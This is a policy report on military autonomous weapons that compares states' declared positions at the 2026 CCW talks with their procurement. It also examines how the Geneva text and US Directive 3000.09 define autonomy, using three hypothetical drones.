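# Military AI autonomy: what states declare and what they buy

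## What autonomy in a weapon is, and what public records can show about it

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, identifies, selects and engages a target without a human operator intervening. Governments have debated such weapons at the United Nations since 2013, mainly in Geneva, and by campaigners' count about two-thirds of them now want a treaty. Over the same period, armed forces have bought growing numbers of drones and munitions whose software does work that a pilot or gunner used to do. A state's declared position consists of its statements, votes, working papers and published policies, and its procurement practice consists of its budget requests, contracts, tests, deliveries and fielded weapons. The two are hard to compare because the diplomatic texts deal with functions, above all who picks the target, while public purchase records mostly list products by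 name, price and quantity.

### One drone, six steps

A small drone with a camera and an explosive charge might be sent to destroy vehicles behind an enemy's front line. In the simplest version, a pilot working over a radio link launches the drone, steers it by video, searches the ground for vehicles, concludes that a shape under some trees is an enemy truck and not a farmer's, chooses that truck over the one next to it, and flies the drone into it. These steps are launch, navigation, search, identification, selection and strike, and software can replace the pilot at any of them.

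Launch and navigation are the easiest steps to automate. Autopilots have flown aircraft between points on a map for decades, and where jamming blocks satellite signals, software can compare the camera's view of the ground with a stored map. To search, the drone flies a pattern over a set area while image-recognition software marks anything that looks like a vehicle. The software then identifies each object as a "truck" or "tank", for example, usually with a model trained on many example pictures, and it can get this wrong. Next it selects which object to attack, perhaps by a rule as crude as "the nearest tank". During the strike, software keeps the target in the centre of the image and steers the drone onto it, which engineers call terminal guidance. Armies want terminal guidance because jamming or flying low behind a hill often cuts the radio link in the final seconds.

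A weapon's critical functions are identifying, selecting and engaging a target. A drone is an autonomous weapon if a match between its camera image and the category "truck" is enough to start its dive. It is not one if it flies itself for forty kilometres and then waits while a pilot chooses a truck, or if a pilot marks the truck on a screen and leaves the final dive to terminal guidance, because in both cases a person identifies and selects the target. Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition that campaigns for a treaty, draws a similar line, saying that a system functions autonomously when sensor processing can trigger force automatically, but some governments draw the line elsewhere.

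As Kayser noted in *Increasing autonomy in weapons systems* (2022), weapons that detect a target and apply force based on sensor input have existed for years. Most were defensive, stayed in one place with their operator beside them, and reacted only to a narrow set of target types. A warship's gun that fires on incoming missiles is the standard example. A loitering munition, an expendable armed drone that can wait over an area before it strikes, lacks most of those limits.

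CNAS, a Washington think tank, counts the munition, launching platform, sensor, targeting process and communications links as parts of a weapon system, even when they are on different machines. The software that picks a drone's targets may therefore run on a ground station or a second aircraft and not appear in the drone's own specification.

### How much the human does

An operator can control a weapon in three basic ways. In an operator-confirmed engagement, the weapon may find, track and propose a target, but a person has to approve each strike. Under supervision, the weapon attacks on its own unless a person watching stops it. Stopping it requires a working link and enough time to react. Under parameters-only control, a person sets the type of target, the area and the hours of operation before launch and has no part in the individual strikes. Military writers describe these arrangements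 as having a human in, on or out of the loop, respectively.

In practice there is no sharp line between these. An operator who approves a new proposal every few seconds is not much of a check, and tight parameters can amount to real control. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from AI and also wants a treaty, argues that a weapon has no more autonomy than a fire-and-forget missile if a person sets its exact target, timing and method and it cannot change them. A weapon under constant live control may have no more autonomy in practice than a remotely piloted drone. The strongest concerns are about weapons that get neither specific orders nor live supervision. For weapons in between, the details of the limits matter, and *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020) tries to work out which practical elements make up human control.

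Many weapons could offer more than one of these arrangements as a setting. Which one a crew uses depends on orders and rules of engagement, and armies seldom publish those.

Decision-support systems are separate from autonomous weapons. They sift drone video, intercepted calls or other data and propose targets. A person then decides, and any weapon can carry out the strike. *Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blanchard and Goussac, 2025), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), points out that this sort of military AI also changes the human role in decisions to use force, yet the Geneva talks cover only lethal autonomous weapons. A state could therefore fully keep a promise about autonomous weapons while software proposed most of its targets. The stakes may be just as high. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity*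 (2026) cites reports that link military AI more broadly to serious harm to civilians in American operations in Iran and Israeli operations in Gaza.

### The convention and the law

Most of the diplomacy on autonomous weapons has taken place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties, according to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) list *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW*. The convention contains only general provisions, while the bans and restrictions are in protocols, which the parties can add to. UNODA's *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* lists five so far, on fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers and explosive remnants of war. The blinding-laser protocol of 1995 banned a weapon before anyone had used it. Expert meetings on autonomous weapons began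 in 2014, and a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) has continued the work since 2017. In September 2026 the group adopted a non-binding set of elements for a possible instrument.

The CCW decides by consensus, which Ebo and Prizeman, two UN disarmament officials, define in *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations* (2026) as the absence of a formal objection. A state can let a text through and put its reservations on record, but one objection stops a decision, so every party has a veto in practice. The veto also applies to procedure. Varella reports in *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* (2024) that the parties had to hold their annual meeting informally because Russia would confirm the rules of procedure only with restrictions on observers. Early in the week of the November 2026 Review Conference, a clear majority backed negotiations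 on a binding protocol. Løvold, who writes for an advocacy group that favours a treaty, reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) that Russia held out until "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate".

States can get round a veto. Under Article 8 of the convention, any party can propose a new protocol, and if a majority of parties (now at least 65) agree, a negotiating conference must follow, as Stop Killer Robots reminded governments before the Review Conference. Supporters can also take a treaty to another forum. When North Korea, Iran and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty in 2013, its supporters took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by 154 votes to 3.

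Consensus also makes states' positions harder to read. Ebo and Prizeman observe that delegations can hide behind the one that objects. A state that keeps quiet in Geneva may favour a text, or may be glad that another state is taking the blame for stopping it.

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, applies to autonomous weapons as to all others. Those who plan or launch an attack must distinguish civilians from combatants, refrain if they expect civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain, and take feasible precautions to spare civilians. IHL also forbids weapons that cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering. These rules do not ban autonomy as such, and *A Compilation of Materials Apparently Reflective of States' Views*, from Harvard Law School's programme on armed conflict (HLS PILAC), reports that no legal instrument in the field defines "autonomous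 weapon". Much therefore depends on where and when someone uses the weapon. A loitering munition that searches for tanks might be lawful over empty desert and unlawful over a town.

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, quoted in the Lieber Institute's *The Future of Warfare*, requires a party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The state conducts this legal review itself, and the article does not provide for outside inspection or require the state to publish the result. The United States, Israel, India, Pakistan and Turkey are not parties to the protocol, though the United States reviews its weapons as a matter of national policy. According to the Lieber Institute, Russia wants each state to set any limits itself through Article 36, which would make unpublished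 national reviews the main safeguard.

### From budget request to battlefield

Public evidence that a state is acquiring an autonomous weapon generally gets stronger as the program moves from budget request to approved funding, contract, test, delivery and use in combat. Evidence from each stage still leaves some questions unanswered.

A budget request shows that officials wanted a programme and how they chose to describe it, but the legislature may never fund it. The description is weak evidence of whether the programme involves autonomous targeting, because budget headings often blur the distinction that SIPRI's *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017) makes between autonomy for mobility and autonomy for targeting. A line called "autonomous vehicles" may fund a supply truck that follows the truck in front, while work on target recognition may sit under "sensors". Countries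 also differ in how much they publish. SIPRI's *Mapping the Innovation* lists government-funded autonomy projects for the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union, India, Japan and Russia. It has no such list for China, but this does not mean that China funds no such projects.

A parliament's vote to fund a programme gives it political approval, but ministries can still delay it, cancel it or shift the funds. A contract is a firmer commitment because it names a supplier and obliges the state to pay. However, its headline value may be a ceiling for future orders, with only a small first order placed. The technical annex, which might show whether the software selects targets, is seldom published, and the public usually gets the company's press release instead.

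A test proves that a function worked at least once, in conditions the testers picked. If ten drones hold formation, the test shows that they can navigate, but not that they can select or attack targets. Companies can also demonstrate prototypes before they have a contract, so a successful demonstration is not evidence that a state has bought anything.

Delivery proves that a military has the weapons, and sometimes how many, but not what they will be able to do a year later. A drone that arrives with terminal guidance alone can gain target recognition through a software update, with no new contract or shipment for outsiders to notice. Extra hardware can also arrive separately. One of Kayser's ten examples of growing autonomy is Agile Condor, a high-performance computer for a drone to carry.

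Use in combat is the best evidence that a state fields a weapon, but poor evidence that the weapon is autonomous. Video of a drone hitting a tank looks the same whether a pilot or software chose the tank. Wreckage may contain a camera and a processor without showing who approved the strike. The Future of Life Institute's *A Diplomat's Guide to Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2024) describes manufacture and sale as well documented, and mentions reports of use in recent conflicts but few independently verified accounts. In November 2026, ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported activists' assessment that drones able to strike independently had appeared in select instances, without a widespread rollout. The ladder therefore ranks evidence by how sure an outsider can be that a state has a weapon. A test report from halfway up the ladder can be better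 evidence of who chooses the target than many combat videos.

### Who keeps count

The usual source for state positions is Automated Decision Research, which tracks which governments support a legally binding instrument. Stop Killer Robots' *Research and monitoring* describes it as the campaign's own monitoring team, created in 2021. *The Political Landscape* (2025), a guide to national positions, puts its April 2025 tally at 129 in favour, 12 against and 54 undecided. By August 2026 the campaign's figure was 130. In November, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gave a count from the mid-point of the Review Conference. These numbers need not conflict, since about a third of the UN's members are outside the CCW, but anyone who quotes one should say what it counts.

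A total also leaves out why each state was classified as it was. The Future of Life Institute's 2024 guide, which refers readers to Automated Decision Research for updates, listed China as a supporter, although China had backed a ban only on "fully autonomous" weapons and only "if and when conditions are ripe". It counted Germany as a supporter on the basis of the 2021 coalition agreement of a government that has since fallen. It listed France as undeclared, although France was ready to negotiate measures without defining the final instrument. Blanchard and Goussac interviewed officials from every UN regional group in confidence and found that states weigh considerations they rarely voice in public, so the debate falsely looks like a yes-or-no choice about a treaty. Since the tally comes from campaigners who want that treaty, each entry is worth checking against the statements behind it.

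The HLS PILAC compilation collects states' own material, from formal statements to remarks by officials who appear able to speak for their government, but does not assess its legal weight. Human Rights Watch reviewed country positions in 2020, and its review is now useful mainly for seeing which states have since changed position.

The Future of Life Institute maintains Autonomous Weapons Watch, a database of autonomous weapons in development or on sale and their manufacturers. Automated Decision Research also tracks existing and announced weapons. Such lists depend on open sources, which are often vague or contradictory about what the software does, and they have low thresholds for inclusion. Autonomous Weapons Watch includes Hanwha's Arion-SMET, a South Korean robotic vehicle whose main job is carrying supplies. Automated Decision Research looks for features "that might be informative"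 and does not claim that every entry is an autonomous weapon. SIPRI's 2017 dataset is more exact about functions but is nine years old.

An entry in any of these lists is good evidence that a product with some autonomous features exists. Contracts, delivery records and reporting from the field are needed to establish how many units a given state has bought, which software version they run and which mode their crews use.

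## What states have declared at the United Nations and elsewhere

In September 2026 the parties to the CCW adopted a common text on lethal autonomous weapons by consensus, but in November they could not agree to negotiate a treaty from it. Governments' statements between those two decisions are a better guide to their positions than most of their statements from the previous decade, because diplomats had to react to specific wording and a specific next step.

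### Where governments stood

Much of this was recorded at one meeting in the week of 7 September, when delegations preparing for the November Review Conference responded to the new text. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* is an automatic transcript of that meeting. A few words are garbled, but the positions are clear.

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted a treaty fastest. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) reports that in October they called for twenty-five days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. They argue that the technology is moving quickly and that discussion has gone on long enough. Austria told the September meeting that "another deliberative mandate will not solve any outstanding issues", and that without common rules a mass of national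 interpretations would undermine the law. Ireland said that simply renewing the expert group's mandate was "no longer appropriate". Panama doubted that repeating ten years of discussion was worth the cost, and proposed that the group meet for at most five days if states chose to continue the discussions anyway. It also wanted to explore the majority route under Article 8. Brazil still considers the CCW the best place for a treaty, but said the goal "cannot be indefinitely postponed".

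France, Germany, Italy, Switzerland, Norway and Spain favour the two-tier approach, which would ban autonomous weapons that cannot be used lawfully and regulate the rest. So does New Zealand. The rules these governments want are close to those the seven want, but the two groups differ more in what they would give up to keep every military power in the talks. France said the next mandate "could be" a negotiating one, then offered to work on whatever could win consensus. Switzerland wants a binding instrument but would accept a mix of legally and politically binding parts, and Norway took a similar position. Germany regretted some omissions from the September text but called it "an excellent result, given the differences in positions", and asked for a "meaningful instrument" without saying whether it should be legally binding. Italy recalled having started with "a higher level of ambition".

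Singapore argued most directly for patience. Its delegate said that many consider a binding treaty the gold standard, but that a premature one would fall short of that and would "hardly be considered effective" if the states with the most capable weapons stayed out. Norway addressed the related worry that too much remains unsettled, saying that states can resolve the open issues during negotiations and needed only a starting point, which they now have. This does not answer Singapore's objection, because a treaty can settle every issue and still lack the states with the most capable weapons. To answer it, supporters of a treaty would have to argue that one without the major powers would still change what those powers do, and none of them made that argument at the September meeting.

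The United States prefers guidance to new law. Its delegate praised the text, especially the passages on human judgment, but said "the group simply needs more time" on subjects including how existing IHL applies to these weapons and when a modified weapon needs a new legal review. The United States proposed a multi-year mandate, technical subgroups and voluntary exchanges between states on their practice. Løvold writes that the United States and Russia both want any eventual text to consist of voluntary guidelines.

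Russia's delegate saw no "convincing arguments" for additional limits or bans on autonomous weapons, and claimed that the weapons bring large advantages because they can reduce the kind of harm international humanitarian law exists to prevent. Russia says that human control is important but that the forms it takes "should be left up to states to decide". Russia would then decide what counts as human control of its own weapons, so no outsider could show that a Russian weapon lacks it.

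In one of the shortest statements, China supported the "continuous development of rules" for new technologies within the convention and said it expected a "mutually acceptable mandate" reached by consensus. It neither asked for a treaty nor opposed one, which fits its earlier, heavily conditional support for a ban. India was more open about its reluctance. It wanted more time for deliberation, said that states live in "different security realities", and warned against stigmatising the technology or creating parallel sets of rules.

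Turkey took the firmest position of any state outside the group that later voted against negotiations. On 4 September, according to the UN transcript, its delegate opposed treating the expert group's work as a step towards a binding instrument or the basis for one. Turkey joined the consensus on the understanding that the text creates no new duties and does not require constant human control over every phase of a weapon's use. Israel briefly stressed that the outcome prejudged nothing about its legal nature. CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) lists Israel, the United States and Russia as opponents of stronger terms in November.

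South Korea and the United Kingdom put the process first. South Korea's priority is "bringing all major states into the process", and it was ready to accept the chair's draft as it stood a day before adoption. The United Kingdom wants a mandate that builds on the text and can "preserve the consensus achieved last week". Neither country asked for a binding instrument or ruled one out.

Ukraine, which is at war and depends heavily on drones, has said little in this debate. It did not speak in the September meeting's discussion of autonomous weapons. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which draws on the Guardian for its account of the November conference, groups Ukraine with the European and NATO states, outside the bloc of seven.

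### The set of elements

Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the GGE from 2024, worked from a single draft, which he called the rolling text and revised after each round of comments. The version of 18 December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), has five parts, covering what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon, the application of IHL, prohibitions and measures for human control, the precautions a state should take over a weapon's lifetime, and responsibility for its use. The final report of 4 September 2026 covers the same topics.

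Paragraph 25 of the report covers any combination of weapons and other components that can identify, select and engage a target with lethal effect without intervention by a human operator. The wording of this formula affects which weapons count, and EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) calls it a mixed success. The report affirms that international humanitarian law applies to these weapons, sets out prohibitions, and calls for "control and human judgment" so that their use complies with the law. States are to carry out legal reviews, take measures against bias, and ensure that people can understand how the weapons will be used and what effects to expect. The report also states that responsibility cannot pass from humans to a machine.

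Several paragraphs of the report use the word "must". Turkey listed paragraphs 31, 32, 34, 37, 41 and 42 and insisted that they reflect only obligations each state already has. The report's recommendations support that reading, since they ask the Review Conference to endorse the elements without prejudice to any later result.

Compared with the December draft, the report lost a good deal. Several of the losses are visible only because delegations named them afterwards.

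| Subject | Draft of 18 December 2025 | Report of 4 September 2026 | Who objected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable effects | Ban on use if effects in attack cannot be anticipated and limited | Gone, by the account of Brazil and the Red Cross | Not public |
| Making and trading | States to refrain from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring weapons that cannot be used lawfully | Gone | "Some delegations", according to the chair |
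| Human assessment | A human to assess legal duties, including the effects of target selection | Human review of machine-selected targets gone | United States and Russia, by press accounts |
| Ethics | Due regard for ethical considerations | Gone | United States and Russia, by press accounts |
| Mission parameters | No significant change by the system without a human | Missing, according to France and Norway | Not public |
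| Modified weapons | Review of changes that significantly affect targeting | Missing, according to France and Ireland | Not public, though the United States said the group needed more time |
| Incidents | Internal mechanisms to investigate and report possible violations | Apparently cut back | The chair cited states' internal matters |

The best-known deletion, of requirements for reliability, predictability and traceability, is not in the table because the December draft never contained them. Brazil complained that they had been in every earlier version, but none of those words is in the December text. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) welcomed their inclusion in paragraph 39(c) of the August draft, which also required explainability. It explained that the paragraph, together with the ban on unpredictable effects, put the existing prohibition of indiscriminate attacks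 into practice. The requirements therefore entered the draft in 2026 and were removed on the last day. The final text is weaker than the December draft mainly on human assessment, on modification, and on the manufacture and transfer of unlawful weapons.

The chair publicly explained some of the changes in the session of 3 September (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026). He said he had removed the paragraph on manufacture and transfer because some delegations could not accept "shall", a word used in treaties, while "should" would weaken duties that states already have. Austria and Brazil regretted its removal. The chair also said that some delegations objected to terms in paragraph 39 that they did not regard as agreed terms of IHL or as having a shared meaning. He kept the terms for the time being and added clarifications.

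On the final day of talks, American and Russian diplomats reportedly pushed through extensive edits that weakened a draft UN agreement on military AI. Tan (2026), in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, a dispatch for the Chinese state agency Xinhua, relays this from a Washington Post investigation based on documents and three people with knowledge of the talks. According to the investigation, the edits deleted the requirements of predictable and reliable operation, the reference to ethics, and human review of targets identified by an AI system. They were made in a closed meeting, with the UN cameras off and civil society excluded. The United States and Russia each brought about ten lawyers, nearly twice the number of diplomats in other delegations, and smaller delegations could not keep up. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) and NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards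 from draft U.N. agreement* (2026) carry the same story.

These accounts all repeat one newspaper's reporting, so they do not corroborate each other. Austria partly corroborated the reporting when it told the September meeting that a few delegations had proposed last-minute changes, some of them fundamental, but it did not name the delegations. Tan adds that the Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons contains several provisions similar to the deleted ones. If so, US armed forces still had to follow requirements similar to those the United States removed from the international text, and the United States objected more to an international commitment than to the requirements themselves.

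The limit on mission parameters may also have been dropped in those last hours. On the afternoon of 4 September, Turkey was still recording its interpretation of a paragraph on that subject. A few days later, Norway said that a requirement for human authorisation of material changes to mission and target parameters had been left out of the report. In August the ICRC had praised specific measures for exercising human control. It now called the outcome a missed opportunity because the text mostly recalls general rules and gives developers and users too little direction, though it still considered the text a sufficient basis for negotiations.

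### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee at the Review Conference, circulated a draft mandate on 23 October. It provided for fifteen days of negotiations in each of 2027 and 2028, ending in a draft protocol. That timetable was a year slower than the seven states wanted. Belgium had warned earlier that month that failure to adopt a treaty mandate "would significantly weaken stakeholders' confidence" in the convention.

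The conference opened on Monday 16 November with Russia blocking its agenda. Schialer's approach still had a clear majority early in the week, and about a dozen states backed a one-year deadline. According to Løvold, the text then shrank in stages. On Thursday evening all its operative parts were in square brackets, which mark disputed wording. "Consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate", and a new sentence suggested that the result would mostly clarify or codify existing law.

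On Friday afternoon the draft proposed negotiating a "framework protocol". Few in the room seemed to understand the term, since the CCW is itself a framework with protocols attached. During the night the majority settled for a protocol, then for an instrument with "the presumption of a protocol", and then for an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. Around two in the morning the proposal was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to the prohibitions. Delegates in the corridors said the head of its delegation claimed to have no instructions from Moscow that would allow negotiations of any kind. By half past three the word and the prohibitions had been removed, and the parties agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

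The GGE will do that work in 2027 and 2028. JURIST, a legal news service, reports that states will wait until the drafting ends to decide whether the result will be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, called the compromise a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear negotiating mandate.

The verb "elaborate" probably matters less than the night's argument over it suggests. In 2019 the General Assembly, on a Russian proposal, set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and that committee produced a treaty. But that mandate named a convention as the goal, whereas the new CCW mandate names only "an instrument" and omits the prohibitions and restrictions that would have shaped its content. It does go a step further than the 2023 mandate, which asked the group to formulate elements of an instrument.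 Any one state can still block the instrument's adoption.

### How large the majority is

The largest figure in circulation for government support is 163, the number of states that voted on 29 October for a resolution in the First Committee, the disarmament committee of the UN General Assembly. The resolution urges the parties to the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument" for autonomous weapons. The United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel voted against it, and nine states abstained. A year earlier, 156 states had voted for a resolution on autonomous weapons that Stop Killer Robots welcomed. Every UN member can vote, including those that are not parties to the CCW. Because the resolution refers only to "an instrument", a government that wants voluntary guidelines could vote for it without contradicting itself. The vote therefore measures support for ending the discussion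 phase, which is broader than support for binding law.

The figure of 98 comes from Stop Killer Robots, which published it halfway through the Review Conference and stated in the headline that these states support a legally binding instrument. JURIST makes a weaker claim about the same count, that these states support negotiating an instrument or are open to doing so. A state described as open may firmly demand an instrument, as Ireland does, or may be willing to go along if others do.

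Other counts use a different threshold. In early September Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) put the number of states in favour of moving to negotiations at 76, of which 70 were parties to the CCW. The increase from 76 to 98 in ten weeks probably reflects both changes in states' positions and differences in what was counted. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) describes joint statements, which are firmer evidence because each government has approved the words, whereas a campaign's tally depends on how the campaign interprets a speech. In September 2025 Brazil read a statement for 42 countries that called the rolling text "a sufficient basis" for the group's work and said they were ready to negotiate on it. A year later Brazil spoke for 47, and Algeria spoke separately for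 the African parties.

The 70 parties that Human Rights Watch counted in September are more than the 65 that Article 8 requires for a negotiating conference, but they had not used that route by the end of the November conference. One reason is probably that many of them value the presence of the major military powers more than a quick treaty. South Africa, for example, asked for a clear negotiating mandate and in the same speech warned against moving the subject outside the convention.

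### Commitments made outside the convention

The main political commitment on military AI outside Geneva came from the United States. In February 2023 the Biden administration launched a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, and issued a revised text that November. The declaration is expressly non-binding. States that endorse it agree to conduct legal reviews, have senior officials oversee high-consequence uses, test systems, train their users, and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. It covers military AI generally, including the targeting software that the CCW talks leave out. It does not require a person to select or approve each target.

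Nearly sixty states, including the United Kingdom, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea, had endorsed the US-led Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy by the end of 2024, but China and Russia had not. The first version included a call for states to keep humans in control of decisions on the use of nuclear weapons, which the November 2023 revision dropped.

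The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits on responsible AI in the military domain (REAIM). At the first, in The Hague in February 2023, about sixty governments, including the United States and China, endorsed a call to action. At the second, in Seoul in September 2024, about the same number endorsed a "Blueprint for Action", which restored the sentence on nuclear weapons. The United States endorsed it, but China, which attended, did not. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 governments attending signed the closing document, and the United States and China did not sign.

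Each REAIM summit produces a new text, so a government can leave the process without withdrawing, by not signing the next one. Its earlier signature stands but becomes dated. The United States, for example, remains the author of the Political Declaration but declined the most recent REAIM commitments. Russia has endorsed neither the declaration nor any of the summit documents.

### How firmly each kind of declaration binds

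States' most binding commitments are in treaties. The Geneva Conventions and, for states that joined it, Additional Protocol I bind governments whatever technology they use, and courts can apply them. No treaty rule deals specifically with autonomy in weapons, so a state that violates these treaties with an autonomous weapon breaks the general rule on distinction or precautions, as it would with artillery.

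The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons is published national policy. It binds the American officials and officers it addresses, who can face consequences for ignoring it, but other states have no claim under it. The US government can also change it without other states' agreement. Tan reports that a presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered an update within ninety days, which the administration had not published by late September.

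Political declarations rank lower because nobody inside or outside the state has to enforce them. The REAIM documents are in this group. In practice the set of elements is too, although all parties to the CCW accepted it and it is more specific than anything ranked above it. A General Assembly resolution is a recommendation and has similar weight. Such texts still have some use, because a government that has agreed in writing that control and human judgment are needed will find it harder to defend a weapon that allows neither.

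Statements made in a meeting are the least binding declarations, and the September session shows how quickly states can retreat from them. On Thursday 3 September, Switzerland described the chair's draft as the minimum basis for moving forward, and Brazil said that any further dilution would be "untenable". By the end of the following night, the draft had lost several more safeguards, and both countries joined the consensus on the weakened text.

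## How the definition decides whether a weapon counts

Suppose a government promises never to field a lethal autonomous weapon and then buys a drone that hunts for tanks on its own. It has broken the promise if it used the definition in the text that the GGE adopted in September 2026, but not if it used the one in China's 2018 working paper, because China reserved the term for weapons that, among other things, nobody can stop once they start. The United States would call the same drone autonomous but could still buy it, because a definition does not ban anything by itself. To judge a purchase, an outsider needs to know both the promise and the definition behind it.

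### Three drones

Three imaginary drones with the same airframe, camera and warhead show where the definitions part.

Drone A searches an assigned area of 5 km by 5 km for up to thirty minutes and strikes any tank it finds without human confirmation. Drone B's pilot selects a tank on the screen. The radio link fails 500 metres from the tank, and software steers the drone the rest of the way, which takes about 18 seconds at 100 km/h. Drone C works like drone A but needs a person to approve each strike. A software setting can turn off this requirement.

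### The text agreed in Geneva

Paragraph 25 of the GGE's report covers weapons and components that together are "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" without a human operator intervening. Shortly before the adoption on 4 September, the chair stated the group's understanding that a system's purpose and main function do not matter. "What matters is what a system is capable of doing," he said, according to the United Nations transcript. Some states had proposed wording based on purpose or function, but the group did not accept it.

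Every weapon has some human input, so the definition also needs a rule for how much input takes a weapon out of the category. Half of that rule is in the December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS, under which a weapon still counts if a human operator sets the parameters of its targets. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, the chair added this in the same revision that restored "identify" alongside "select and engage". Without the rule, a government could argue that an officer who enters "tank" as the target type has already identified the target, so the weapon performs only two of the three functions.

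Under an exception added in the final version, a system falls outside the characterisation when the people planning or carrying out the attack have determined the specific target or "specific group of targets". The chair explained that these people must have picked out the group themselves, for example a particular formation. A category of targets from which the system chooses does not qualify. Norway gave examples in the 1 September debate, recorded in a United Nations transcript. An enemy vehicle with a known licence plate is a specific target, and a convoy of tanks moving down a particular road is a specific group. Three known enemy fighters in different parts of the battlefield are not a group, so a weapon sent after all three would count as autonomous.

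Bangladesh had asked for the phrase "group of specific targets", which would have required a human to pick every member of the group. Under the wording the chair explained, an operator can choose a convoy without looking at each vehicle in it.

Drone A counts because "any tank" is a category, and drone B does not because its pilot chose one tank. Drone C probably counts, because it can do everything drone A does once someone changes a setting. But each time an operator presses the button, they have arguably determined the specific target, and the exception depends on what people do in an attack, not on what the machine could do without them. The chair said the sentences belong together, but that does not settle which one prevails.

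According to the United Nations record of 31 August, Ireland called the exception a loophole. Its delegate argued that the operator's assessment of a target becomes less reliable the longer and farther a weapon flies. This hardly matters over drone B's 18 seconds, but it would for a munition that spent an hour approaching a convoy. Brazil wanted the exception to depend also on the moment and circumstances of the attack. Israel replied that the essential question is who determines the target, and Singapore pointed out that nobody can determine the circumstances of an attack in advance, only anticipate them. The chair's explanation on 4 September dealt with who chose the targets and did not mention time or distance.

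The final text covers components "operating together", whereas earlier drafts covered "functionally integrated" components, meaning roughly those that a weapon needs in order to work. Aurel Sari, a professor of international law, argues at EJIL: Talk! that the new wording could include a loose network in which one sensor finds a target, a second machine checks it and a third fires, with the roles changing from one attack to the next. A sensor that is not a weapon might then need a legal review. A state could therefore buy an autonomous weapon in pieces, under several contracts, without any single contract describing one.

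States also disagreed about lethality. Greece, Israel and South Korea wanted the opening sentence to mention lethal force, while Belgium feared that this would exclude less-than-lethal weapons. In August the ICRC had urged states not to reduce the paragraph's scope. The adopted sentence refers to loss of life, but a sub-paragraph keeps weapons that can kill within the definition even when a particular use does not kill. The three drones attack crewed tanks, so the mention of lethality does not affect whether they count.

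### The Pentagon's classes

The US defines autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons in Directive 3000.09, which the DoD (2023) reissued in January 2023. The directive classes a weapon as autonomous if, after activation, it "can select and engage targets" without further operator input, even if a person is supervising and could stop it. A semi-autonomous weapon "is intended to only engage" individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. The classification matters because some autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials.

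The directive defines a specific target group almost as the chair later did in Geneva. A particular formation of enemy tanks qualifies, but a particular model of tank does not. Drone A is therefore autonomous. Drone B is semi-autonomous, because the directive lets software perform functions such as terminal guidance as long as an operator still decides which target to strike.

Drone C is semi-autonomous in that, with the button on, it "is intended" to hit only what an operator approves. It is also autonomous, because after a change of setting it "can" attack without approval. Real weapons raise the same difficulty. The Lieber Institute's *Why Binding Limitations on Autonomous Weapons Will Remain Elusive* criticises the Pentagon's definitions as imprecise because many existing weapons fit several of them depending on their mode. Its example is C-RAM, which defends against rockets, artillery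 shells and mortar rounds. An American firm could therefore sell drone C as semi-autonomous even though the Geneva text would probably cover it.

The directive also treats some homing missiles that find their target only after launch as semi-autonomous, if the crew's procedures make it as likely as possible that only the chosen targets are in view when the seeker switches on. By the same reasoning, drone A might be semi-autonomous if an operator sees a tank platoon and sends the drone to search a circle 200 metres wide around it, even though the drone was autonomous when it searched the large box with the same software. The definitions give no area or flight time at which the class changes.

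The definition is hard to apply partly because the verb "select" has no agreed meaning. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, shows that military doctrine treats selection as a gradual narrowing of candidates. People usually choose the category of target and the machine finds a member of it. If selection includes choosing the category, no existing weapon selects targets alone, so drone A does not count as autonomous. If it means only finding the individual tank, drone A is autonomous, but the definition leaves out the human's role. Sari would instead look at how the operator and machine divide the work.

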